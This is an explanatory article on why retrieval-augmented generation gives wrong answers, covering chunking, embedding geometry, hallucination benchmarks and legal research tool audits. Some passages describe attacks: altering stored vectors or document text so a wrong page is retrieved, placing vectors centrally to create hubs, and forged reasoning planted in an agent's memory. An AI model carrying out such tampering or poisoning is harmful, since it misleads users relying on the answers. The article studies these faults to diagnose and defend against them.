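# Hallucination, Vector-Store Tampering and Constrained Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

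## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question and where it can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using a collection of documents. A search system finds the passages that seem closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term and the basic design. On its own, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Individual facts are hard to look up or correct there. Documents are easier to revise, and Lewis and colleagues could update their system's knowledge by replacing the collection it searched. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) lists scientific research, legal discovery and financial analysis among the current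 uses.

The answers can still be wrong because the search may return the wrong passage, someone may have tampered with the stored material, or the model may misread or invent things even when given the right passage. An integrity check tests whether stored text or vectors are what an authorised source put there, or whether a vector matches its text. Constrained decoding blocks any text that would break a stated rule about the output as the model writes. Which remedy can help depends on the stage at which the fault arose.

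### From manual to answer

Suppose a maintenance manual has two rules for a certain bolt: tighten it to a torque of 45 newton-metres (Nm), and use 10% less if it is lubricated. A mechanic asks what torque to use on the lubricated bolt. The right answer is 45 × 0.9 = 40.5 Nm.

Before she asks her question, software splits the manual into tokens, which are the units of text that a language model handles. Each token is a word or part of a word. The software then groups the tokens into chunks, which are passages that the system stores and retrieves whole. Chunks typically contain 100 to 1,000 tokens, according to Lopez Fune (2026) in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

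Chunk size is a compromise because very small chunks may each lack part of the answer and very large ones include irrelevant text. Where the text is cut also matters. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, report that their test system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The reason was that the Pacific Ocean off its coast produces 60% of the world's typhoons, but the chunk containing this fact referred to the Philippines only as "the country", and the search missed it. Similarly, cutting the manual between the two torque rules could leave a chunk about lubrication that doesn't name any bolt, and the search could miss that chunk too.

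An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. Lopez Fune gives lengths from 384 to 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so the vector for a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa should be close to the vector for one about a dog resting on a couch and far from the vector for one about the stock market. The vectors go into a vector store, a database that finds the stored vectors nearest to a given one. Li and colleagues cover several vector stores, including Milvus, Qdrant and Chroma.

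The mechanic's question goes through the same embedding model and comes out as one more vector. Most systems compare it with the stored vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors q and d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system sorts the chunks by this score and keeps the best k, which is called top-k retrieval. Lewis and colleagues trained with a k of 5 or 10. Many systems then run a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each retrieved chunk together to improve the order of the chunks.

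The surviving chunks and the question together form the prompt, the text to which the language model responds. The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question x, a retrieved passage z and the tokens already written: p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. (Constrained decoding intervenes here, by removing tokens before the pick.)

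This procedure does not force the model to keep to the retrieved text. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, presumably by drawing on its parameters. This helps when the parameters hold the right fact, but a model that can go beyond the retrieved text can also write a torque value that isn't in any manual.

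The pipeline described so far searches once and then answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer "agentic" systems, describes designs in which the model decides when to search, rewrites its query and searches again. In the single-pass design, an early mistake carries through to the answer because the model cannot request missing text. An agentic system may recover, but each further search also ranks stored chunks and can fail in the same way.

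### The angular margin

Suppose the right page of the manual is 20 degrees from the mechanic's question, the page for a similar bolt on another assembly is 25 degrees away, and a page on ordering spare parts is much further away.

| Page | Angle to the question | Cosine similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right bolt | 20° | 0.940 | 1 |
| A similar bolt | 25° | 0.906 | 2 |
| Ordering spare parts | 60° | 0.500 | 3 |

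The right page is closer to the question by 25° − 20° = 5°. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, call this difference the angular margin. It is the angle between the question and the nearest wrong chunk, minus the angle between the question and the right chunk. If several chunks are relevant, the closest counts as the right one. They define the margin only when the right chunk ranks first. If the nearest wrong chunk's vector turns towards the question by more than the margin, that chunk takes first place. In the example, a turn of 6° would bring the similar bolt's page to 19° from the question and rank it first.

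A margin of five degrees is realistic. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured a median margin of 5.2 degrees with one embedding model and 7.4 degrees with another. Across five document collections, the medians ranged from 2.1 to 7.4 degrees. The margin was below 0.6 degrees for one SQuAD question in twenty with the first model, and below 0.8 degrees with the second. These figures cover only questions for which the right passage ranked first, which on SQuAD were 78% of the answerable questions with the first model and 70% with the second. The rest had no margin to measure, though the right passage may still have been among the top k.

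A small margin makes a ranking fragile even if nobody interferes. In Lopez Fune's example, the two pages' cosine scores differ by 0.033. Rephrasing the question or moving a chunk boundary shifts both scores a little, and the pages can change places if one score shifts relative to the other by more than that gap. Lopez Fune ran the experiments on synthetic vectors, so they demonstrate a mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs with real text.

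When the right page ranks second, the effect depends on k, the number of chunks the system retrieves. With k = 1, the model never receives the right page. With k = 2, it receives both pages and has to match each of the two torques to the correct bolt.

### Five wrong torques

The mechanic can get a wrong figure because the search returns the other bolt's page. The model may then accurately report the torque on that page. Researchers call such an answer faithful, meaning that the retrieved text supports it, even if that text is false or about the wrong bolt.

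She can also get a wrong answer because someone with access to the documents has changed 45 to 85. The search finds the correct page, the model subtracts 10%, and the answer is 76.5 Nm, nearly twice the torque the bolt should bear. This answer is also faithful to the page. An attacker who cannot edit existing pages may be able to add new ones. Both kinds of false text are called planted text.

A subtler attack, vector tampering, leaves the manual's text unchanged and alters the vectors in the store. The vector for the similar bolt's page was originally 25 degrees from the question's vector. The attacker changes it to 15 degrees, so the page now ranks first. Proofreading the manual will not reveal the change. If the system retrieves a single chunk, the prompt is the same as it would have been after an innocent search error, so the mechanic cannot tell from the answer which of the two occurred.

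The remaining two errors happen with the right page, unaltered, in the prompt. In one, the model answers 54, a number that no rule on the page yields. This is a hallucination, which here means content that the retrieved text does not support. In the other, the model uses both rules but gets the arithmetic wrong, for instance by subtracting 10 Nm instead of 10%, and answers 35. Strictly speaking, the page does not support 35 either, but the model started from the correct inputs and made its mistake in the calculation. Leung and colleagues report a real case of this second kind. Asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more, their system named the right company but added together two numbers from the retrieved text and gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million.

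### Seven failure points, two layers

The practice of tracing a wrong answer to a stage of the pipeline comes largely from *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024). The group, at Deakin University, drew on three of its own systems: a tool that helps doctoral students review research papers, a tutor that answers students' questions from course material, and a biomedical question-answering system that it tested on 1,000 questions. The paper lists the failure points but does not report how often each occurs, and the researchers who checked the biomedical answers were not medical experts. Later diagnostic schemes have nonetheless built on the list.

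The seven points sort fairly well into two layers, meaning stages of the system rather than layers of a neural network. The embedding layer covers how the system turns texts into vectors, stores them and matches them, and so determines which chunks reach the model. In the reasoning layer, the language model uses those chunks to produce an answer. A reasoning-layer error is a wrong answer that the model produces even though the retrieved text is sufficient and correct. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a framework for repairing failed answers, makes much the same distinction between what it calls retriever errors and reasoning errors.

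| Failure point | What happens | With the bolt | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP1 Missing content | The documents hold no answer, and the system gives one anyway | The manual omits the bolt; the model supplies a torque | Neither, strictly: a gap in the collection, then a hallucination |
| FP2 Missed the top-ranked documents | The right chunk ranks too low for retrieval | The other bolt's page comes first | Embedding |
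| FP3 Not in context | The search finds the right chunk, but the system drops it when it trims the results to fit the prompt | The lubrication rule falls out | Embedding, in the broad sense of selection |
| FP4 Not extracted | The answer is in the prompt, and the model fails to get it out | The model writes 54 | Reasoning |
| FP5 Wrong format | The model ignores an instruction about the form of the answer | A paragraph in place of a table | Reasoning |
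| FP6 Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed for the need | "Less than the dry torque" | Reasoning, or a vague question |
| FP7 Incomplete | The answer leaves out something that was in the prompt | "45 Nm", with no word on lubrication | Reasoning |

The division is less clear in agentic systems. *Doctor-RAG* has a separate category for searches that fail because the model reasoned badly and looked for the wrong thing. The retrieved text then lacks what is needed, but the language model caused the error.

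*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns the catalogue into a procedure that assigns each wrong answer one failure point. The procedure first checks for answers to unanswerable questions, then for format errors. Next it checks whether the search retrieved at least 70% of the sentences needed as evidence, and whether at least 70% reached the prompt. It records FP4 only if the model had all of the evidence and still answered wrongly. A language model classifies the remaining errors.

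One of their case studies, on the overlap between neighbouring chunks (the stretch of text that both contain), shows why such a breakdown is useful. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without overlap. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, likewise found no measurable benefit from overlap, using a different search method. But in the case study, the search missed less of the evidence without overlap, while the later trimming lost more. An engineer who had looked only at accuracy would have dismissed the setting as irrelevant, whereas the breakdown suggested adding a reranker.

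Leung and colleagues distinguished 16 types of error across four stages. They had a language model assign 832 wrong answers from their test system to these stages, and it attributed 28.7% to chunking, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to generation. By that count, about two thirds of the errors arose before the model began to write. The shares are rough, because the automatic diagnosis agreed with human annotators on the stage only 57.8% of the time. It also attributed too many errors to generation, 122 of the 377 that people checked by hand, compared with the annotators' 93. The earlier stages therefore probably account for somewhat more of the errors than the percentages suggest.

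The researchers then improved retrieval by splitting documents along sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the model. Errors fell from 832 to 534, but those attributed to generation rose from 272 to 288. Better retrieval did little for the reasoning layer, at least in this system.

All of this work deals with unintentional faults. Barnett and colleagues describe ordinary engineering faults and assume no attacker, and Leung and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial inputs and faults in the document collection. Yet Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that OWASP, a body that publishes rankings of software security risks, now lists weaknesses in vectors and embeddings among the top risks for applications built on language models. An engineer who applied the seven points to the tampered vector would arrive at FP2 and might then tune an embedding model that was working correctly. None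 of the seven points covers the page that someone has edited to 85 Nm, because the documents contain an answer, the search ranks it first, it reaches the prompt, and the model extracts it correctly.

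## Hallucination when the right documents are in the prompt

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in models that reason step by step, distinguishes factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it. An answer can meet either standard and fail the other. When someone edits the manual to read 85 Nm, the mechanic's answer is faithful to its source but wrong.

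### Unfaithful or untrue

| | Right for the bolt | Wrong for the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved page supports the answer | 40.5 Nm, worked out from the original page | 76.5 Nm, worked out from the page edited to 85 |
| The retrieved page does not support it | 40.5 Nm from the model's memory, although the edited page gives 85 | 54 Nm, a figure with no source |

In the lower left cell, the model ignores the page and gives a torque that it learned in training, perhaps from another copy of the manual. The torque happens to be correct, but if the manufacturer had since revised it from 45 to 50, the model would have given the mechanic the old value.

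Hallucination, as used so far, covers the whole lower row, but other studies define it differently. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) splits each answer into single claims and labels each claim by source and correctness. It counts a claim from outside the supplied text as recall if it is true and as hallucination if it is false. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or cites a source that does not support it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) accept support from either the documents or the model's training, and treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem. A hallucination rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to what another would have found.

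### Inventing, overriding and misreading

A model can cite a real source and still misrepresent its contents. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of test questions, and described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the error.

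A model's memory can also override the text. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 open-weight models, partly on passages that contradict the real-world answer. For each question, they also prepared a version of the passage without the key information. A model succeeded only if it gave the passage's answer when there was one and declined when there was not. All 39 models did worse on the contradictory passages. Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) succeeded on 70.7% of the questions with true passages and 34.8% with contradictory ones. When judged only on whether it answered and declined at the right times, it succeeded on 75.7% and 69.7%, respectively. Most of the drop therefore came from answers that did not match the altered passage, and memory is the most likely source of those answers.

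In the third kind of error, the model uses the right passage but misinterprets it. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Westlaw's research tool about a 2007 case over the online game Second Life. According to the answer, the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. The mechanic's answer of 35 Nm, which came from subtracting 10 Nm instead of 10%, is the same kind of error.

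These errors call for different repairs. Yu and colleagues point out that an engineer who finds an unsupported figure in a calculation should go back to its source, while one who finds a correct figure followed by bad arithmetic should check the inference. Both errors produce a wrong final number, so a score based on final answers does not distinguish them.

### Why retrieval does not remove them

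Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, which still influence every token it writes. Magesh and colleagues suggest that in law, a model that has seen far more text stating a general rule than text stating an exception to it may follow the general rule even when the search has supplied the exception. The same could happen with the bolt if most manuals in the training data give dry torques. Models also often overlook relevant material in the middle of long prompts, which Mishra and colleagues list among the limits of simply retrieving more.

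Training may also favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining. Yu and colleagues find reasonable support across several studies for the hypothesis that such rewards make models more likely to answer. However, they note that nobody has yet run the decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model under different rewards and hold everything else fixed.

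### Sufficient context

Before attributing a hallucination to the model, one has to know whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient for a question if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, whether or not that answer is correct. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless the context gives a way to decide between them.

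The definition does not require the text to be true, so the page edited to 85 Nm is sufficient context for the mechanic's question. An error counts as a reasoning-layer error only if the text is both sufficient and correct, and a sufficiency test checks only the first condition. But a system can apply this test while running, without knowing the right answer.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs, including hard cases in which the text was closely related to the question but did not answer it. They then compared automatic methods with these labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with the human label 93% of the time. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text agreed 81% of the time, but that method requires having the answer in advance.

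They used the Gemini labels to sort questions from three standard sets. One of these, Musique, has questions that require the reader to combine two to four facts. It comes with its own supporting passages, but 55.4% of its contexts were insufficient. The models, all from 2024, gave wrong answers with both sufficient and insufficient contexts. When the context was sufficient, they answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Some of these errors occurred because the models failed to combine the facts, especially when the question needed arithmetic, and others because the reference answer disagreed with the source. The researchers could not identify the cause of a substantial number of them.

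Models also abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of that drop is desirable, because a model should answer when it has the right documents. But the models also answered many questions for which the documents were inadequate. Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of any related text raises a model's confidence.

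Refusing to answer whenever the sufficiency label marks the context as insufficient would lose good answers, because the models were right on 35–62% of those questions. Some of these correct answers came from training, some from guessing between two options, and some from combining the passage with information learned in training. Joren and colleagues instead fed the label and the model's stated confidence into a small statistical model that predicted errors, and had the system abstain above a chosen level of risk. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. On Musique, the label added nothing for the weakest model, Gemma 27B, which got so few questions right that its confidence score already provided most of the information needed to predict errors.

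Questions with sufficient context may differ in difficulty from questions without it, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each question twice, once with the key information and once without. They measured how often a model answered when the information was missing (over-answering) and how often it declined when the information was present (over-abstention). Gemma 4 over-answered 23.0% of the time and over-abstained 7.5%. Most models also over-answered more than they over-abstained, but Olmo 3 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, over-answered only 12.2% of the time and over-abstained 48.4%. A system that never answered would never over-answer, so neither rate means much alone. Training showed the same trade-off, as more examples of answering increased over-answering and more examples of abstaining increased over-abstention.

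### Errors that carry forward

An agentic system searches several times, so later steps can build on an early mistake. Mishra and colleagues formalize this with a working memory M. When the model draws an intermediate conclusion c at step t, the memory for the next step becomes M ∪ {c}, whether or not c is true or supported by a retrieved passage. If the model misreads the bolt's size in its first search and stores the wrong size, its second search will look for the torque of a bolt that the mechanic does not have.

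Yu and colleagues describe a model that had to find the remainder of 1024 divided by 33, which is 1, and wrote 29. It made three more mistakes of the same type and used the wrong remainders in later products. The final answer matched the working, so checking that the two were consistent would not have caught the errors. Correcting only the final answer would have left the errors in the working.

It is harder to say how fast such errors accumulate. If each of five steps were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a later search can expose an earlier mistake or build on it. Fan and colleagues found more hallucination in the later turns of a conversation, which they attribute to models building on their own earlier errors. Yu and colleagues cite only one direct demonstration of errors being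 reused through stored memory, a deliberate attack in which forged reasoning entered an agent's memory and came back in later tasks. It shows that stored errors can resurface, but doesn't measure how often ordinary errors do.

### The legal research tools of 2024

Some vendors nevertheless marketed retrieval as a solution to hallucination. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised legal citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, tested such products in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. Legal experts scored the responses by hand. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, agreed with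 the original scores on 85.4% of a sample.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for false statements. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues do not offer the rates as estimates for everyday legal work.

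The 33% figure also does not measure reasoning-layer errors, because the study's definition of hallucination includes answers that faithfully report the wrong case. The researchers found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 49% of Practical Law's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Multiplying the reasoning-error shares by each tool's overall hallucination rate puts hallucinations involving reasoning errors at roughly 20% of all Westlaw answers and 5% of all Lexis+ AI answers. These are approximations, because one answer could have several causes and the researchers could not see exactly which passages the model had received.

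### Rates for newer models

Figures from later tests range from 0% to more than 50%, mostly because the tasks differ. In the simplest task, from Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, models searched long documents for a figure that the documents did not contain. The score is the share of 204 questions on which they did not make one up. In the grounding test in Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard*, models write long answers based on a supplied document. In the first version of that test, Google DeepMind (2024) had judge models disqualify answers that failed to address the request before checking the remaining answers against the document, so a low score can reflect unhelpful answers as well as unsupported ones.

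Fan and colleagues set a harder task, with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and follow-up questions added by another model. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge model fetches the source's full text and checks whether it supports the claim. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of these decisions. The tested model finds its own sources by web search, so some errors start with a poor search.

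| Test and date of results | What the figure measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| *The FACTS Leaderboard*, December 2025 | Acceptable grounded answers (higher is better) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% |
| Fan and colleagues, February 2026 | Hallucinated claims (lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.5: about 30% with web search, about 60% without |
| Dilmegani, August 2026 | No invented figure (higher is better) | Claude Fable 5 as an agent 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% |
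| Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 | Answers given without the needed text (lower is better) | Gemma 4 31B 23.0%, Qwen3.6 27B 27.9% without a thinking step and 56.6% with one |

The best 2026 models have thus nearly stopped inventing a single missing figure, at least in Dilmegani's test. This result does not carry over to every situation where a model should say it does not know. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% in that test but was wrong on 23.1% of the questions designed to test uncertainty in *HalluWorld* (2026), where the right response is "cannot determine". *HalluWorld* uses simulated environments rather than documents.

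The judge models that produce most of these figures also make errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, compared two models' answers to questions that the supplied text only partly covered. When a stronger model replaced the judge, it found many more added claims in both models' answers, and the difference between the two disappeared. The study also tested RAGAS, a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, on 20 answers that its author had labelled by hand. RAGAS matched the author's labels on 15. It counted "I don't have that information" and arithmetic on figures from the text as unsupported statements. By that rule, the mechanic's correct answer of 40.5 Nm would be a hallucination, because the page contains only 45 and 10%.

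*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that searches repeatedly, reports a similar problem. The claims its judge marked as unsupported typically combined several passages rather than inventing anything. The full system also seemed at first to be no more faithful than a simple one on two of the models tested, but the judge had been given an incomplete log of the retrieved passages. When the developers logged every passage, the full system showed an advantage.

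### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do so with rewards for correct results. Some evidence supports the common claim that this makes them hallucinate more. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated more in long answers than the comparison models. In the FACTS grounding results, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, below the 45.6% of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

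By contrast, Fan and colleagues found that thinking reduced hallucination, although more thinking did not always reduce it further. In one part of *HalluWorld*, reasoning models hallucinated on 5.9–21.0% of questions and standard models on 26.3–56.5%, but this gap is partly due to the test setup, which let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens and standard models only 256.

Almost all of these comparisons pit one complete model against another. The models differ in training data, rewards and size as well as in whether they reason, so any of these could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that a specified intervention causes, and ΔF the change in factual reliability. The claimed trade-off exists for that intervention if

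ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where the researcher fixes δ_R and δ_F in advance as the smallest changes that matter. Everything except the intervention has to stay the same, including the starting model, the questions and the evaluator. Their survey draws on 312 papers and reports available by 30 August 2026. They examined 58 sources against this criterion, 34 of them from that collection, and none met it. Dropping the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty did not change the result. They are careful to add that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless.

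Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, published after that cut-off, comes closer in one respect. They ran 12 of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without thinking, so each model served as its own control. With thinking on, over-answering rose in ten of the twelve, often by more than 20 percentage points, and over-abstention fell in the same ten. In Qwen3.6 27B, for example, over-answering rose from 27.9% to 56.6% and over-abstention fell from 6.4% to 2.1%. This looks more like a greater readiness to answer than a general loss of accuracy. The benchmark still falls short of the stricter test because it measures answering and abstaining, not ΔR.

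This is the more useful comparison for a retrieval system, because the danger is a confident answer when the page is missing. But the effect of thinking varies even within the Qwen family. It cut over-answering from 32.1% to 17.3% in Qwen3.5 9B but raised it from 35.3% to 57.6% in Qwen3.5 4B.

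## Retrieval errors caused by the limits of embeddings

Even when nobody has tampered with the vector store, the search may leave the right chunk out of the prompt because of how embeddings work. A single fixed-length vector has to represent everything in a chunk and lie close to the embedding of every question the chunk could help answer.

### Pairs of pages that no question can retrieve

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so every page and every question is in effect a point on a circle. If four pages lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D, the two nearest to any question are always neighbours. A search for the two nearest pages can return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A and C or B and D. If A gives a bolt's torque and C gives the rule for lubricated bolts, no wording of a mechanic's question will retrieve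 exactly those two. Rearranging the pages only changes which pairs cannot be retrieved. With three numbers per embedding, the pages can be placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, and all six pairs become retrievable.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give the general argument. Let A be a table with a row for each question and a column for each document, containing 1 where the document is relevant and 0 elsewhere. Embeddings of d numbers produce a table of scores, B = UᵀV, where U holds the question vectors and V the document vectors. The rank of B, which is its number of independent rows, is at most d. For the search to work, each row of B needs a threshold with all the relevant scores above it and all the others below. Subtracting the thresholds leaves a table that is positive exactly where A has a 1, and this raises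 the rank by at most one. The lowest rank that any table with this pattern of signs can have is the pattern's sign rank. Therefore

d ≥ sign rank(2A − 1) − 1

where 2A − 1 simply replaces the 0s in A with −1s. Some patterns have arbitrarily high sign rank, so for any fixed d there are combinations of documents that embeddings of that length cannot return.

The proof does not identify which real questions need such combinations. To estimate how many documents it takes to reach the limit, Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text, trying to make every pair of documents the top two results for some query. For each number of dimensions they tested, they added documents until the optimiser failed. They then fitted a cubic curve to the failure points, which came from small collections. Extrapolating the curve gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions,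 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

They also wrote a natural-language test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 invented profiles of people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two correct profiles, drawn from a pool of 46. That pool can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

Leading embedding models of 2025 placed less than 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. Even when the collection contained only the 46 profiles, the best model placed less than 60% of the correct ones in the top two. Yet the task is easy for a language model that can read the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and all 46 profiles in one prompt.

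### Whether the number of dimensions is to blame

Later work accepts the theorem but disputes that it explains these scores. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). A query's vector can then hold the coefficients of a polynomial, and its dot product with document j is the polynomial's value at j. To retrieve documents 2 and 5, use

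−(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 4.5)(x − 5.5)

which is positive at 2 and 5 and negative at every other whole number. In general, k relevant documents require at most 2k changes of sign, so 2k + 1 dimensions suffice however large the collection is. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, reach the same upper bound for cosine similarity and prove that at least k − 1 dimensions are necessary. The models that failed on LIMIT had 1,024 or more.

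But the polynomial trick is useless in practice because the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be almost equal. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, require relevant documents to score at least m above a threshold and the rest at least m below it. For 50,000 documents and k = 2, the m they can guarantee for the trick is about 10⁻²⁰, which rounding errors would swamp. They then show that achieving the best possible m, roughly 1/(2√k), requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) for n documents. Going from a million documents to a billion raises that number by only about half. *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* similarly proves that when each number in an embedding has a fixed precision, the dimension must grow at least logarithmically with the size of the collection.

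Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested real embeddings on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question, used the known answers to compute a query vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The main exception was a dataset with a median of 529 relevant documents per question, a case where the theory predicts difficulty. The query vectors that embedding models produced rarely retrieved more than 50% of the relevant documents and often retrieved less than 25%. The stored document vectors therefore allowed much better retrieval than the models' query vectors achieved.

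Training does not reliably prevent these errors. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents requires reasoning, Wikum and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model until it retrieved 98.2% of the relevant documents for its training questions, but it retrieved only 24.5% for new ones. They also constructed an artificial task for which a small network could embed every question perfectly, and proved that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it. It is unknown whether real questions are hard for the same reason.

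Results from training on LIMIT seem to conflict. Weller and colleagues trained on other attributes, got at most 2.8% of the correct profiles into the top ten, and concluded that unfamiliar material was not the problem. S and colleagues trained on some of LIMIT's own questions, raised the figure from about 1% to 40%, and attributed the earlier failures to unfamiliar material. But a model trained on those questions can learn which 46 profiles are ever correct. Ranking those 46 first in random order would give 22%, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the test. On new questions, Wikum and colleagues' trained model placed 6.8% of the correct profiles in the top two, compared with 4.3% for picking two of the 46 at random.

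### Hubs and crowded collections

Some chunks turn up in the results for a great many unrelated questions. The measure of this is the k-occurrence Nₖ(x), the number of questions for which chunk x is among the top k. Its average is k × (number of questions) ÷ (number of chunks). A hub is a chunk whose k-occurrence is far above the average. To measure hubness across a whole collection, researchers use the skewness of the k-occurrences,

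mean of (Nₖ − μ)³ / σ³

where μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. As *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains, the result is 0 if the distribution is symmetric and rises when a few items collect many more appearances than the rest.

*MINER* (2026) reports on an image search with 8,231 queries, 3,248 images and k = 10. An even spread would give each image about 25 appearances, but the worst hub had 212, and 1.6% of the images never appeared. The skewness of the appearance counts was 2.35. A correction that lowers the scores of items close to many queries reduced it to 1.80, though the worst hub still appeared 182 times.

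Hubs form because a point near the centre of a cloud is closer to the other points than they are to one another. If D independent random numbers with variance 1 make up each vector, two vectors typically lie √(2D) apart, but each lies only √D from the centre. In high dimensions nearly all distances are close to these typical values, so even a slightly central position gives a vector an advantage with many queries. In Lopez Fune's simulations, hubness increased with dimension. (An attacker can exploit the effect by placing vectors at the centre, which is normally almost empty, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*)

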